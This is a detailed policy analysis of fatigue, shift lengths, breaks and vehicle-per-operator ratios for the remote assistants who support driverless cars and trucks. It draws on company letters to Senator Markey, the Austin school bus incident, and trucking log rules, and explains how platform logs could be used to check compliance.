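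Aurora's roster meets two of the British limits for air traffic controllers. Nobody works more than 48 hours in any six days, below the maximum of 50, and the 12 hours between shifts match the minimum. An assistant who travels an hour each way and spends an hour on meals and washing still has nine hours for sleep.

Aurora's shift is two hours longer than a controller's longest duty period, and two and a half hours longer than a controller's longest night duty. Aurora's night staff also appear to work three or four nights in a row, while a controller may work only two.

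The surveys of American drone crews, who worked similar shifts, are a good reason for Aurora to check whether its assistants make more mistakes in the last three hours of a 12-hour shift than in the first three. The surveys don't prove that a shift of that length is unsafe for someone who answers requests from a truck.

Aurora sensibly tells its assistants to leave their workstations during breaks, but it doesn't disclose how many breaks they get. Five two-hour sessions with four half-hour breaks, the usual British pattern, would fill exactly 12 hours. With only a half-hour lunch and two 15-minute breaks over the same 12 hours, the stretches of work would average two and three-quarter hours.

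The company also has a fatigue risk management programme, as does Nuro. Nuro's description of its programme covers policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, but not maximum duty times or minimum rest periods, so outsiders can't tell how long its operators work.

### Breaks at May Mobility and Tesla

May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for transit authorities and ride-hailing companies, has the most detailed break policy of the seven. Most of its assistants work from 9:45 am to 6 pm. According to its letter, they must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch. This comes to 80 minutes of breaks and six hours and 55 minutes of work.

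Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat. They get two mandatory 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch, and can take more breaks if their team leader approves.

The next table shows the average stretch of work under each schedule. The last column counts only breaks of at least 30 minutes, so shorter breaks are counted as part of the session. For comparison, the bottom row shows a controller on the longest British morning duty who takes three half-hour breaks.

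| | Time at the desk | Total breaks | Average stretch if every break counts | Average session if only 30-minute breaks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 6 h 55 min | 80 min | 59 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Tesla | 7 h 30 min | 60 min | 1 h 53 min | 4 h |
| British controller | 7 h | 90 min | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min |

The two companies' schedules look very different if every break counts, but almost the same if only half-hour breaks do. A law that capped sessions at two hours would therefore have to define a break to make clear whether either company complied. Neither schedule meets the British standard of 30 minutes of break time for every two hours.

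May Mobility's schedule is better suited to monitoring than Tesla's. Most of the vigilance decrement happens in the first half hour of a stretch. May Mobility's stretches last 59 minutes, so about half the working time comes after that point, compared with 73% at Tesla. This advantage depends on 10-minute breaks being long enough for operators to recover, which would need testing.

Tesla's average also assumes evenly spaced breaks, but Tesla's letter doesn't say when they fall. If an operator starts at 08:00, takes a break at 10:00, has lunch at 12:00 and takes the other break at 12:45, they would then work from 13:00 to 16:30 without stopping. A maximum time between breaks, like May Mobility's 75 minutes, prevents this.

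Tesla's limit of five consecutive days helps with fatigue that builds up over a week. At the typical shift length, five days come to 42.5 hours, including breaks. But the company doesn't give a minimum rest period between shifts, so an operator could in principle finish late one evening and start early the next morning.

### Relying on operators to report fatigue

Before each shift, May Mobility's assistants fill out a questionnaire that covers whether they are well rested, and a manager assesses whether they can do the job that day. These checks could catch someone who was up all night and admits it, but are less likely to catch someone who has slept five hours a night for a week and feels normal. A three-minute reaction test would be a useful addition because it doesn't depend on the operator's own judgment.

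Operators also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for reporting fatigue. Aurora promises not to retaliate, and May Mobility describes removing a tired assistant from active work as non-disciplinary. Tesla's policy is less clear. Its operators may stop working if they report symptoms of fatigue, but "drowsy or fatigued driving" leads to immediate removal from duty and possibly dismissal. An operator who has already worked for an hour while drowsy may decide it is safer not to report it.

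Aurora, May Mobility and Waymo restrict personal phones at the workstation. This is reasonable because people with phones and magazines often ignored the screen in the four-hour experiment, but it may also make quiet shifts harder to sit through. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) recommends breaks or side tasks to keep staff focused during long shifts. The report, from the research organisation MITRE, draws on visits to operations centres for automated vehicles. A suitable side task might be reviewing recorded requests, which an operator can stop at once when a vehicle needs help.

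### Logging out at Waymo

Waymo's example shifts run from 5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am. Each lasts nine hours and overlaps the next by an hour, which leaves time for a handover. The afternoon and night shifts would fit within the British limits for controllers, but the early shift would not, because a duty that includes any time before 5:30 am counts as night work and must end by 7:30 am.

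Waymo's letter doesn't specify a minimum number of breaks. Agents can log out when they are tired instead of waiting for a scheduled break, and the software immediately stops sending them requests and gives their work to other agents.

The drawback is that agents have to recognise when they need a break and feel free to take it. Most people in the maze experiment didn't notice when they had too many robots. Waymo also measures how quickly its agents handle requests and whether their answers are correct. If colleagues are already struggling with a surge, a conscientious agent will probably stay at the desk. A required break after two hours, in addition to the freedom to log out, would protect that agent.

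Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes, and they must retrain before returning to live work. This keeps an agent who misunderstood a rule from repeating the error, but retraining won't fix the cause if the agent was tired from a poor night's sleep or from being in the ninth hour of a shift.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office criticised this because of transmission delays, foreign licences and data security. Using agents there could, however, reduce night work. When it is 2 am in San Francisco, it is late afternoon or early evening in Manila, so a rested agent there could replace a tired one in Arizona. But an agent in Manila who covers San Francisco's morning rush hour works around midnight. Waymo doesn't disclose which hours its Philippine agents cover, or whether its example shifts apply there.

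### How many vehicles each operator has

Only Waymo published enough to estimate a ratio. Its figures give about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. That counts the whole fleet, so the number of vehicles on the road per agent on duty can't be higher. The number per agent at a desk could be, because the roughly 70 agents on duty may include people on a break. If each agent took an hour's break in a nine-hour shift, about 62 would be at their desks, or one for every 48 vehicles in the fleet.

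Waymo also reports that its cars drive over four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. The mileage allows a rough estimate of how many cars are driving at once. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles driven each hour. If a car averages 15 to 20 miles per hour, including stops at lights, between 1,200 and 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. The ratio is higher at busy times. The average speed is an assumption, so the estimate could be off by several cars per agent in either direction.

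The same figures can be used to estimate the most help the cars could be getting. With 70 agents on duty at all times, there are 11,760 agent-hours a week, or one for about every 34 rides. If agents are busy no more than 70% of the time, they can spend an average of up to 74 seconds on each ride, enough for two or three 30-second requests. The cars may need much less.

Waymo also trains and certifies the 70 agents for particular kinds of request, and its software matches each request with an available agent with the right certificate. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialised American team handles collisions and contact with the police. If only 20 of the 70 could answer a certain kind of request, a sudden run of those requests could cause long waits while the other 50 agents sat idle, a risk that the overall ratio of vehicles to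 agents doesn't show.

Waymo refused to disclose its internal ratios because competitors could learn from them about its engineering and growth plans. That reason is plausible for a detailed breakdown by city and hour, which might reveal where the software struggles. It is weaker for an overall figure, which anyone can roughly estimate from the company's own statements.

Zoox didn't give a ratio either, but it says it tracks how busy its operators are across its centres. If they become too busy, it can call in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Unlike a fixed ratio, this responds to changes in demand. Zoox doesn't say how busy its operators have to be before it acts. A threshold of 95%, for example, would leave almost no margin.

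Rudin and colleagues also favour ratios that change with conditions. They describe setting these ratios either by adding up the workload of individual tasks or by starting from the results the whole system must achieve. A company using the first method would measure how long its operators spend on each request, while one using the second might start from the longest acceptable wait for a stopped car. Using both would be safer, because a centre can answer every car within ten seconds and still leave its staff no pause between requests.

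### Whether short requests make limits unnecessary

Companies mainly respond to concerns about workload by saying that their staff answer short requests and don't watch vehicles continuously. Waymo told the senator that an interaction typically lasts seconds and the agent then returns to the pool. Tesla's operators monitor a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. Zoox describes its operators as outside the loop until a car requests help, although it also says their team monitors the fleet.

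The evidence for a 30-minute limit on sessions comes from people who had to search for rare signals. Waymo's agents do a different job, which is a good reason not to apply either that limit or China's limit of three taxis per officer to them.

Short requests can add up to demanding work. An operator who is busy 70% of the time with 30-second requests judges 84 traffic scenes an hour, or about 630 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Each may involve a different street and a different problem. None of the companies disclosed how many requests an operator answers per shift, a more informative figure than the length of a typical request.

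As software improves, the requests that remain may also be harder on average. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions at Motional concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share has since fallen to about 6% because its cars can now change lanes and avoid such obstacles without help. If obstacles such as badly parked vans were among the easier requests, operators now spend more of their time on difficult ones. A company that assigns more cars to each operator when requests become less frequent should therefore also check whether each request takes longer.

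The reply doesn't address lack of sleep, which slows reactions to any sudden request. An operator on a quiet night shift may wait 20 minutes for a request, then have to understand a complicated junction within seconds.

Companies have partly protected their vehicles against slow answers. If nobody responds to an Aurora truck, for example, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Protecting against wrong answers is harder, because the software has to recognise that the person is mistaken. All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

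A team at North Carolina State University wants operators to become involved earlier. It describes current systems as reactive, because people generally don't step in until the software alerts them, and proposes a proactive approach. Feng, one of the researchers, warns that people respond late to unexpected events both when they are disengaged and when they have too many vehicles to monitor. If companies had operators follow vehicles before an alert, the case for short sessions and fewer vehicles per person would be much stronger.

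### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so drivers had to stop, but three cars went past.

The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash. These details come from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

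The car initially did the right thing, but a person's answer led it to do the wrong one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey fairly concluded that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance about dangerous advice. The car sent the question because its software couldn't reliably recognise the bus and its signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A car can more easily reject bad advice about a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way.

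Markey's office also asked whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause, because Waymo's typical one-way delay for its American centres is about 150 milliseconds and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The assistant was in Michigan, so the company's use of overseas staff doesn't explain the mistake either.

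The preliminary findings don't mention fatigue or workload. They don't give the assistant's shift, the time since the last break, the number of requests that morning or how long the assistant looked at the scene. It was 8:55 am in Michigan, so someone on Waymo's 5 am shift would have been nearly four hours into it after getting up very early, while someone who had started at 8:30 might have been fresh. The assistant's answer could also have come from a poor camera view, a confusing question or a slip.

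The case is therefore not evidence that the assistant was tired or was handling too many cars. The NTSB is still examining all aspects of the incident and could settle both questions. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The January incident was one of several. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update the software that handles school buses. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

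In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began to review whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished updating its cars. Investigators should find out how many of these cars had requested help. Better software would matter more than better-rested assistants if most had not. If several had received wrong answers, investigators would need to examine the assistants' training, screens and working hours.

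### What the industry's best practice covers

The companies' own standard for remote assistance is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, wrote it to define remote assistance and distinguish it from remote driving. Aurora led the work and says it conforms to the standard. In 2025, outside auditors found that Waymo's programme also conformed.

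The AVSC best practice divides remote assistance into three steps: the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts it to request help, and the assistant responds. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes an example in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder. Driving there is normally forbidden, so the car asks for confirmation. The assistant checks the camera images and confirms that the car may proceed, and the car follows the markings around the equipment.

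The published abstract covers the assistant's tasks, training, examples of triggers and the data that might be useful. Neither the abstract nor the article mentions workload, shift length or the number of vehicles per assistant. Conforming to the best practice is therefore not evidence that a company has enough operators or gives them enough rest.

The best practice treats remote assistance as not safety-critical, because the vehicle remains responsible for driving safely. Koopman, quoted by AutoVision News, welcomed this clarification. He thought frequent requests for help might make a service expensive but not unsafe, and that the danger would come from a confused car that failed to request help. In Austin, however, the car requested help, and the answer made it leave a safe position.

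Rudin and colleagues are more cautious, advising companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it doesn't introduce risks. This is the better starting point after the school bus case. When a wrong answer can send a car past children boarding a bus, a company should be able to show that its operators are as accurate at the end of a shift as at the beginning. It could reasonably leave breaks to its operators if wrong answers only delayed cars. But none of the ten measures that Rudin and colleagues propose for judging an operations centre covers operators' hours or fatigue. Most concern vehicles, such as how long a stopped car waits for a response.

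On 25 August 2026 the consortium published a second document, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). It covers the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants, and human factors that affect their performance. Fatigue and workload would normally be among these, but the abstract mentions neither and gives no limits. Like the 2023 document, the guidance is voluntary.

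### More attention to location than to hours

Markey asked about shifts and ratios, but his office's five main findings concern how often operators step in, where they work, which licences they hold, transmission delays and dangerous advice. On 31 March he asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance. In that letter, Markey (2026) again raised operators' location and qualifications, but not their hours. He also told Axios that he was working on legislation to regulate remote assistants.

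In August, Bot Auto, a driverless trucking company in Houston that was not part of the inquiry, responded to the same concerns by promising to keep all its remote assistants in the United States. According to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*, the assistants monitor operations, speak to police and fire crews, and can help shut down a truck when an officer asks. The company argued that American staff would prevent delays and misunderstandings in an emergency.

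This may help with language and local knowledge, but an assistant working at four in the morning can be just as tired in Texas as in Manila. The article doesn't give Bot Auto's shift lengths, breaks or number of trucks per assistant. These matter more than the assistant's location to a police officer who needs a truck shut down, because an exhausted or overloaded assistant may answer late or stop the wrong truck.

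## Checking compliance from platform logs

Only records made during the shift can show whether remote operators got the breaks their company described in, for example, a letter to a senator. Truck regulators have faced the same problem of verification for decades, because drivers can falsify paper logs to show legal hours. America and Europe therefore require most heavy trucks to carry a device that records driving automatically.

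Remote operators already work through software that keeps a similar record, a platform log of the times of log-ins, assignments, requests and actions. An inspector could use this log to check sessions, shifts and ratios, but as the truck devices show, such checks depend heavily on what the law requires a company to record and keep.

### The American logging device

An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and records when the truck is moving. The federal requirements are in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A typical entry contains the date, time, location, engine hours and mileage, and identifies the driver, the truck and the company. The device makes an entry when the driver logs in or out or changes duty status, and when the engine starts or stops. If none of these events occurs during a drive, the device adds an entry every hour.

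An electronic logging device (ELD) records a truck driver's status as "off duty", "sleeper berth", "driving" or "on duty not driving". It switches to "driving" once the truck moves, and to "on duty not driving" if the truck then stands still for five minutes and the driver doesn't answer a prompt. The driver has to enter "off duty" and "sleeper berth". eCFR's *Driver's record of duty status* gives a specimen day in which a driver reports for work at 6 am, finishes at 8 pm and spends seven and three-quarter hours driving. An ELD could confirm the driving time from the engine, but the engine can't show whether the driver of a parked truck was loading, eating or asleep. For the hours when the truck is parked, an inspector depends mainly on the driver's entries, so companies must also keep supporting documents, such as dispatch and payroll records, to compare with the log.

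Remote monitoring is more like loading a vehicle than driving it, because it doesn't move the vehicle. If someone watches twelve shuttles for two hours and never intervenes, the shuttles' own records won't show that work.

At a roadside check, the driver transfers a standard file covering the current day and the previous seven days. The company must keep the records for six months, with a backup on a separate device. Drivers can correct mistakes if they explain each change, and the company can propose corrections, which take effect only if the driver confirms them. Nobody may erase the original entry. If nobody logs in, the logging device records the driving under an "unidentified driver", and the company must later name the driver or explain why the time is unassigned.

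The device also helps reveal later changes to entries. According to *ELD Functional Specifications FAQs* from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking, the device calculates a check value when it records an event and stores the value with the entry. If someone later changes a time from 14:10 to 13:40, the value no longer matches. This helps catch careless editing, but the formula is public, so a skilled person who can rewrite the file can also recalculate the value.

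### The European tachograph and how drivers cheat it

European trucks carry a tachograph, which records driving, other work, availability and rest. Each driver has a personal card that stores their activities as they move from truck to truck. The regulation that introduced the smart tachograph replaced rules from 1985. The Council of the European Union's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates über Fahrtenschreiber* (2013) includes the agreed text as an annex.

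A smart tachograph also records the truck's position by satellite at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Roadside officers can read some of its data, mainly faults and signs of tampering, by short-range radio as the truck passes. They use this data to choose which trucks to stop, but they can't issue a fine based on it alone.

A well-known way to cheat is to hold a magnet against the gearbox sensor, so that the tachograph records rest while the truck is moving. A driver who does this for the last 90 minutes of a six-hour run has a record of four and a half hours of driving, the European limit before a break. Smart tachographs therefore compare the sensor's readings with separate motion data, such as satellite positions, and record any conflict. Driving on a colleague's card is harder to catch because only the driver's name in the record is wrong.

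American law bans jamming, disabling or reprogramming an ELD, and also bans false entries. A remote platform has no gearbox sensor to tamper with, but the company usually controls the software that writes the log. The best protection is again a second source. If a robotaxi's own log shows that an operator answered it at 12:17, that operator can't have been on a break from 12:00 to 12:30, even if the timesheet records one.

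### What remote platforms record

The replies to Senator Markey suggest that companies already collect most of what an inspector would need. Interiano, writing for Aurora, said that recording begins when an assistant opens the remote assistance software and includes the assistant's unique user ID. Such a recording measures time at the workstation better than a log that starts with the first request, because it should include time spent waiting.

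May Mobility records its assistants' screens for the whole shift. It also logs login attempts and adds every proposal an assistant makes to the vehicle's own log, which provides the second source. But the company permanently deletes its logs after a retention period, and its letter doesn't say how long that period is. An inspector investigating a complaint from three months ago might find that the logs have already been deleted. The six-month minimum for truck records would be easy to copy.

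Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week to assess how well operators recovered the cars. "Session" appears to mean one connection to a car, not the unbroken time at the desk that a fatigue rule would limit. Sampling works for assessing recoveries, but it is a poor way to check working time. If one shift in 20 breaks a limit, a random sample of ten shifts will miss the problem 60% of the time. A computer can check every shift in seconds, so there is no reason to sample.

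Waymo's log-outs show fairly reliably when agents take breaks, because an agent who takes a break without logging out will keep receiving requests and leave cars waiting. Waymo also logs and regularly audits every interaction between an agent and a vehicle.

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025. Its auditors spent several days at one of the centres, examining training, daily practice and whether agents were assisting the vehicles rather than driving them remotely. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention working hours, breaks or vehicles per agent, so the good result is not evidence about any of them. An auditor on site with access to the log could have checked all three with little extra work.

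Motional measures how long it takes to connect to each request and resolve it. None of the seven replies describes using the log to check how long operators work without a break.

### What Germany requires companies to store

German law already requires records of remote driving. Under the ordinance published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, operators log in with a personal key. The company must store the start and end times of each remote drive to the second, with a trip number, the vehicle's identity and the operator's name. It must also store commands sent to the vehicle from outside.

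The vehicle stores data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after any fault, near miss, accident or emergency stop, and the company must send this data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority immediately. The company gives authorities the ordinary start and end times only on request. The authority will therefore hear quickly about a lost radio connection, but may never find out that an operator drove for six hours without a break unless it asks for those times.

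Platforms also store the records by vehicle. If an operator drives 25 cars in a shift, an inspector has to collect the records of all 25 and sort them by the operator's name. Even then, the inspector sees only the drives and not the time the operator spent at the desk waiting for the next car, although waiting can be tiring too.

The vehicle authority, the state authority that approved the operating area, and the authorities that deal with public safety and traffic offences can demand the data if they need it for their work. People with a legal claim after an accident can also demand it. The data must be deleted once nobody needs it for these purposes, and no later than three years after the vehicle stops operating remotely. Labour inspectorates aren't on the list, but they can demand working-time records under the general Working Time Act.

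The November 2024 draft from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport required companies to consent in advance to police and prosecutors entering the control room to carry out traffic checks. The final ordinance doesn't include this requirement, so officers need another legal basis for an unannounced visit. The closest equivalent to a roadside truck check is therefore a written request for data.

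### Turning log-ins into sessions

An inspector with a complete log could check it in six steps:

1. Match identities, so that each person has one identifier in the desk software, the vehicle logs and the roster, even if they use several accounts.
2. Convert all times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and correct known differences between the systems' clocks.
3. List each person's stretches of work in order, from log-in to log-out.
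4. Join two stretches if the gap between them is shorter than a qualifying break.
5. Measure each session from its first log-in to its last log-out, and compare the longest with the limit.
6. For every minute, count the available operators and the machines they are responsible for.

Suppose a rule allows sessions of up to 120 minutes, and only a break of at least 15 minutes ends a session. An operator's log for one morning contains two stretches of work:

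| Log-in | Log-out | Length | Gap before the next stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 08:50 | 50 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 08:56 | 10:10 | 74 minutes | |

Six minutes is too short to count as a break, so the two stretches form one session from 08:00 to 10:10. That session lasts 130 minutes, ten over the limit. A program that checks each stretch separately misses the violation because neither is longer than 74 minutes. If the operator had come back at 09:05 and still logged out at 10:10, there would have been two legal sessions of 50 and 65 minutes.

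Checking breaks from logs requires accurate clocks. Suppose the operator left one desk at 08:50 and started at another at 08:56, but the second desk's clock was ten minutes fast. The log would show a 16-minute gap instead of a six-minute one, hiding the breach. American law lets an ELD's clock differ from UTC by up to ten minutes, which hardly affects an 11-hour driving limit but is too loose for a 15-minute break. A rule for remote operators should allow a difference of only a few seconds, which networked computers can easily achieve.

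An inspector can use the same method to check rest between shifts by setting the qualifying gap to the minimum rest period. Suppose the minimum is 11 hours, and an operator works from 06:00 to 14:00 and again from 22:00 to 06:00. The eight-hour gap is too short to qualify, so the program joins the two shifts into a single 24-hour duty period, which would exceed almost any cap.

### Counting operators and machines each minute

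Checking a ratio limit requires a count for each minute, because operators come and go. Suppose the limit is 1:3 and a company has 12 operators for 36 vehicles. If four operators take a break together at 14:20 and all the vehicles keep running, the remaining eight have 4.5 vehicles each, which is over the limit.

| Time | Operators at their desks | Vehicles on the road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
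| 14:00–14:20 | 12 | 36 | 1:3 |
| 14:20–14:35 | 8 | 36 | 1:4.5 |
| 14:35–15:00 | 12 | 36 | 1:3 |

The company breaks the rule for 15 minutes. The average ratio for an eight-hour shift with only this one break would be 1:3.03, which rounds to 1:3. The roster wouldn't show the breach either, since it lists 12 operators for the whole afternoon.

Staggering the breaks would help but wouldn't be enough, because 11 operators for 36 vehicles is still about 1:3.3. The company needs 13 operators if they take breaks one at a time, or 16 if four leave together. It could also take 12 vehicles off the road before the four go on break.

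The inspector has to leave out trainees and anyone who is steering a vehicle, so the log needs to record what each operator is doing as well as whether they have logged in. It also needs to distinguish vehicles on the road from those that are parked or charging.

A log of requests can also show how long machines wait for help, but only if the company keeps the requests that nobody answered. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. Suppose cars send 100 requests in an hour and withdraw 90 of them after five seconds, while the other ten each wait a minute for an answer. The average wait is 10.5 seconds, even though every car that needed a person waited a full minute. A regulator should ask for separate figures for withdrawn and answered requests.

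### What a log can't show

Platform logs record which account is in use, so they can miss a change of operator. If an operator finishes a two-hour session and carries on under a colleague's account, the log shows two people who each kept to the limit. Tesla and Waymo require a hardware key or similar device at log-in, so a stolen password isn't enough, but a colleague can still log in and let someone else take over. An inspector can look for an account that is active at two desks at once. At Waymo's centres, where doors open only with a badge, the inspector could also look for an account that is active after its owner has left the building. Asking operators to identify themselves again after every break would make sharing accounts more awkward.

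Second jobs are harder to detect because each employer's log can be accurate but leave out the operator's work for the other. Suppose an operator works for one robotaxi company from 06:00 to 14:00 and for another from 16:00 to 22:00 every day. The first company's log shows 16 hours off between shifts and the second's shows 18, but the operator gets only eight hours off overnight, from 22:00 to 06:00.

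American truck rules deal with this by making drivers share their hours. According to the eCFR, a driver who works for several trucking companies in one day must give each of them the full record for that day. A company that uses a driver for the first time or only occasionally must also get a signed statement of the hours the driver worked in the previous seven days and when they last went off duty. Remote operators could give their employers the same information. The rule would also have to cover contractors, since outside vendors help run Waymo's centres in the Philippines. It would still depend on operators reporting their other work honestly, and one who drives for a delivery app in the evening may not think that work is relevant.

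No platform records how long an operator slept before the shift. Eleven hours between log-out and log-in give an operator the chance to sleep, but a parent with a sick baby may sleep for only three. Testing operators' reaction times and letting them report fatigue without punishment are more useful for detecting lack of sleep than keeping a more detailed log.

The log can also show activity from an inattentive operator or none from an attentive one. A person monitoring shuttles may rightly do nothing for an hour, and the log would look the same if they had been asleep. For operators who answer requests, slow replies are some sign of inattention. For those who monitor continuously, the company has to record more, such as responses to test events or eye-tracking data.

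### Attention monitoring and privacy

Tesla uses software to detect inattention, and the German ordinance requires equipment that does so during remote driving. The safety case for such monitoring is strongest for remote driving, because a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres for every second that its driver looks away. It is weaker for an operator waiting for an alert, who can safely look out of the window. A camera that flagged this would make a long shift more unpleasant without protecting anybody.

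These systems also make mistakes, which add up over a shift. Suppose an operator is inattentive for eight minutes in a shift of 400, and the software detects 90% of inattentive minutes but also wrongly flags 3% of attentive ones. It will flag about seven minutes correctly and about 12 wrongly, so more than 60% of the flags will be false. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the desk beep, but a company shouldn't discipline anyone because of such flags alone.

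Operators have good reason to worry about how the recordings are used. A video made to detect drowsiness also shows who yawns, who takes medicine and who talks to the union representative. If operators expect managers to use it against them, they may concentrate on looking attentive rather than on noticing problems such as a fallen passenger.

American truck regulators faced similar concerns. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the rule that made the devices mandatory, discusses harassment separately, covering privacy, data ownership and live tracking. The current rules let drivers see their own records without going through their employer. When a driver uses the truck for authorised personal trips, the device records its location only to within about ten miles, so inspectors can still check working hours without the company learning exactly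 where the driver went.

Europe's stricter rules for drowsiness warnings in cars require the system to delete its data immediately after processing and forbid passing it to anyone else. The German ordinance uses the same European standard for detecting whether a remote driver is attentive. The deletion rule probably applies too, in which case an inspector couldn't obtain the attention data afterwards. The ordinance does require a record when an ignored warning makes the vehicle stop itself, but it doesn't expressly mention warnings that the operator obeys.

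Deleting the video is a sensible compromise, but it would help to keep a count of warnings per hour. If warnings double after the ninth hour of a shift across a whole control room, the shifts are probably too long, and a company can see this without video of anyone's face. It could keep the last minute of video after a crash, when there is a much stronger reason to look at one person. For monitoring, test events are less intrusive than cameras and measure more directly whether the operator notices what matters.

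### Who should hold the data and who can demand it

The truck rules are a reasonable compromise between leaving the log solely with the company and sending everything to the regulator. The company stores the data in a fixed format for a fixed time and must produce it when an official asks. If the company alone held the log, it could change or delete evidence against itself. Sending everything to the regulator would mean it had to protect a huge collection of data on workers, passengers and streets, most of which it would never need.

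The company could make later changes detectable by running each day's log through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and sending only the string to the regulator. If even one log-out time were changed afterwards, the file would produce a different string, and the regulator could tell that it was no longer the original. The string would reveal nothing about the company's operations. This check wouldn't detect entries that were false from the start, so the inspector would still need the vehicles' own logs for comparison.

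A regulator can examine a company's log confidentially and publish only a few results, such as the longest session, the number of sessions over the limit and the worst ratio in any minute. The public could then see whether the company kept its promises, without competitors learning much about where its software struggles. Companies' objections to publishing their ratios are therefore a poor reason to keep the log from a regulator.

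Few regulators seem to have routine access to such records. German authorities can demand the data on remote driving, but the ordinance doesn't cover people who only advise a self-driving car. The ELD rules apply to drivers of commercial trucks and buses, not to a robotaxi company's assistants. Senator Markey could only request information, but federal safety investigators can demand records after an incident, so the public may eventually learn how long the assistant in the Austin school bus case had been working.

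California's regulators can demand information from companies that hold their permits. When companies start certifying in 2028 that they can respond immediately, the Department of Motor Vehicles could ask for a sample of the log with each certificate and check the certificate against it.

Checking California's 11-hour driving limit for remote drivers of heavy vehicles will require a different rule or a device other than the electronic logging device (ELD). Federal regulations (eCFR) require a portable ELD to sit where the driver can see it from the normal driving position, which doesn't work when the driver is in another city. A remote driver may also operate six trucks in a day. A record kept for each driver, like the European driver's card, would suit this work better than one attached to each truck.

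A rule also has to cover missing records, or a company could hide a breach by blaming a software fault. When an electronic logging device (ELD) fails, the driver must tell the company in writing within 24 hours and reconstruct the records for that day and the previous seven. The company normally has eight days to repair the device. A remote operations centre could keep a paper list of who sits at which desk until its log works again. If it has neither a log nor a list, the regulator should treat the missing hours as a breach, because overload is the most likely cause of both a staffing failure and a gap in the records.
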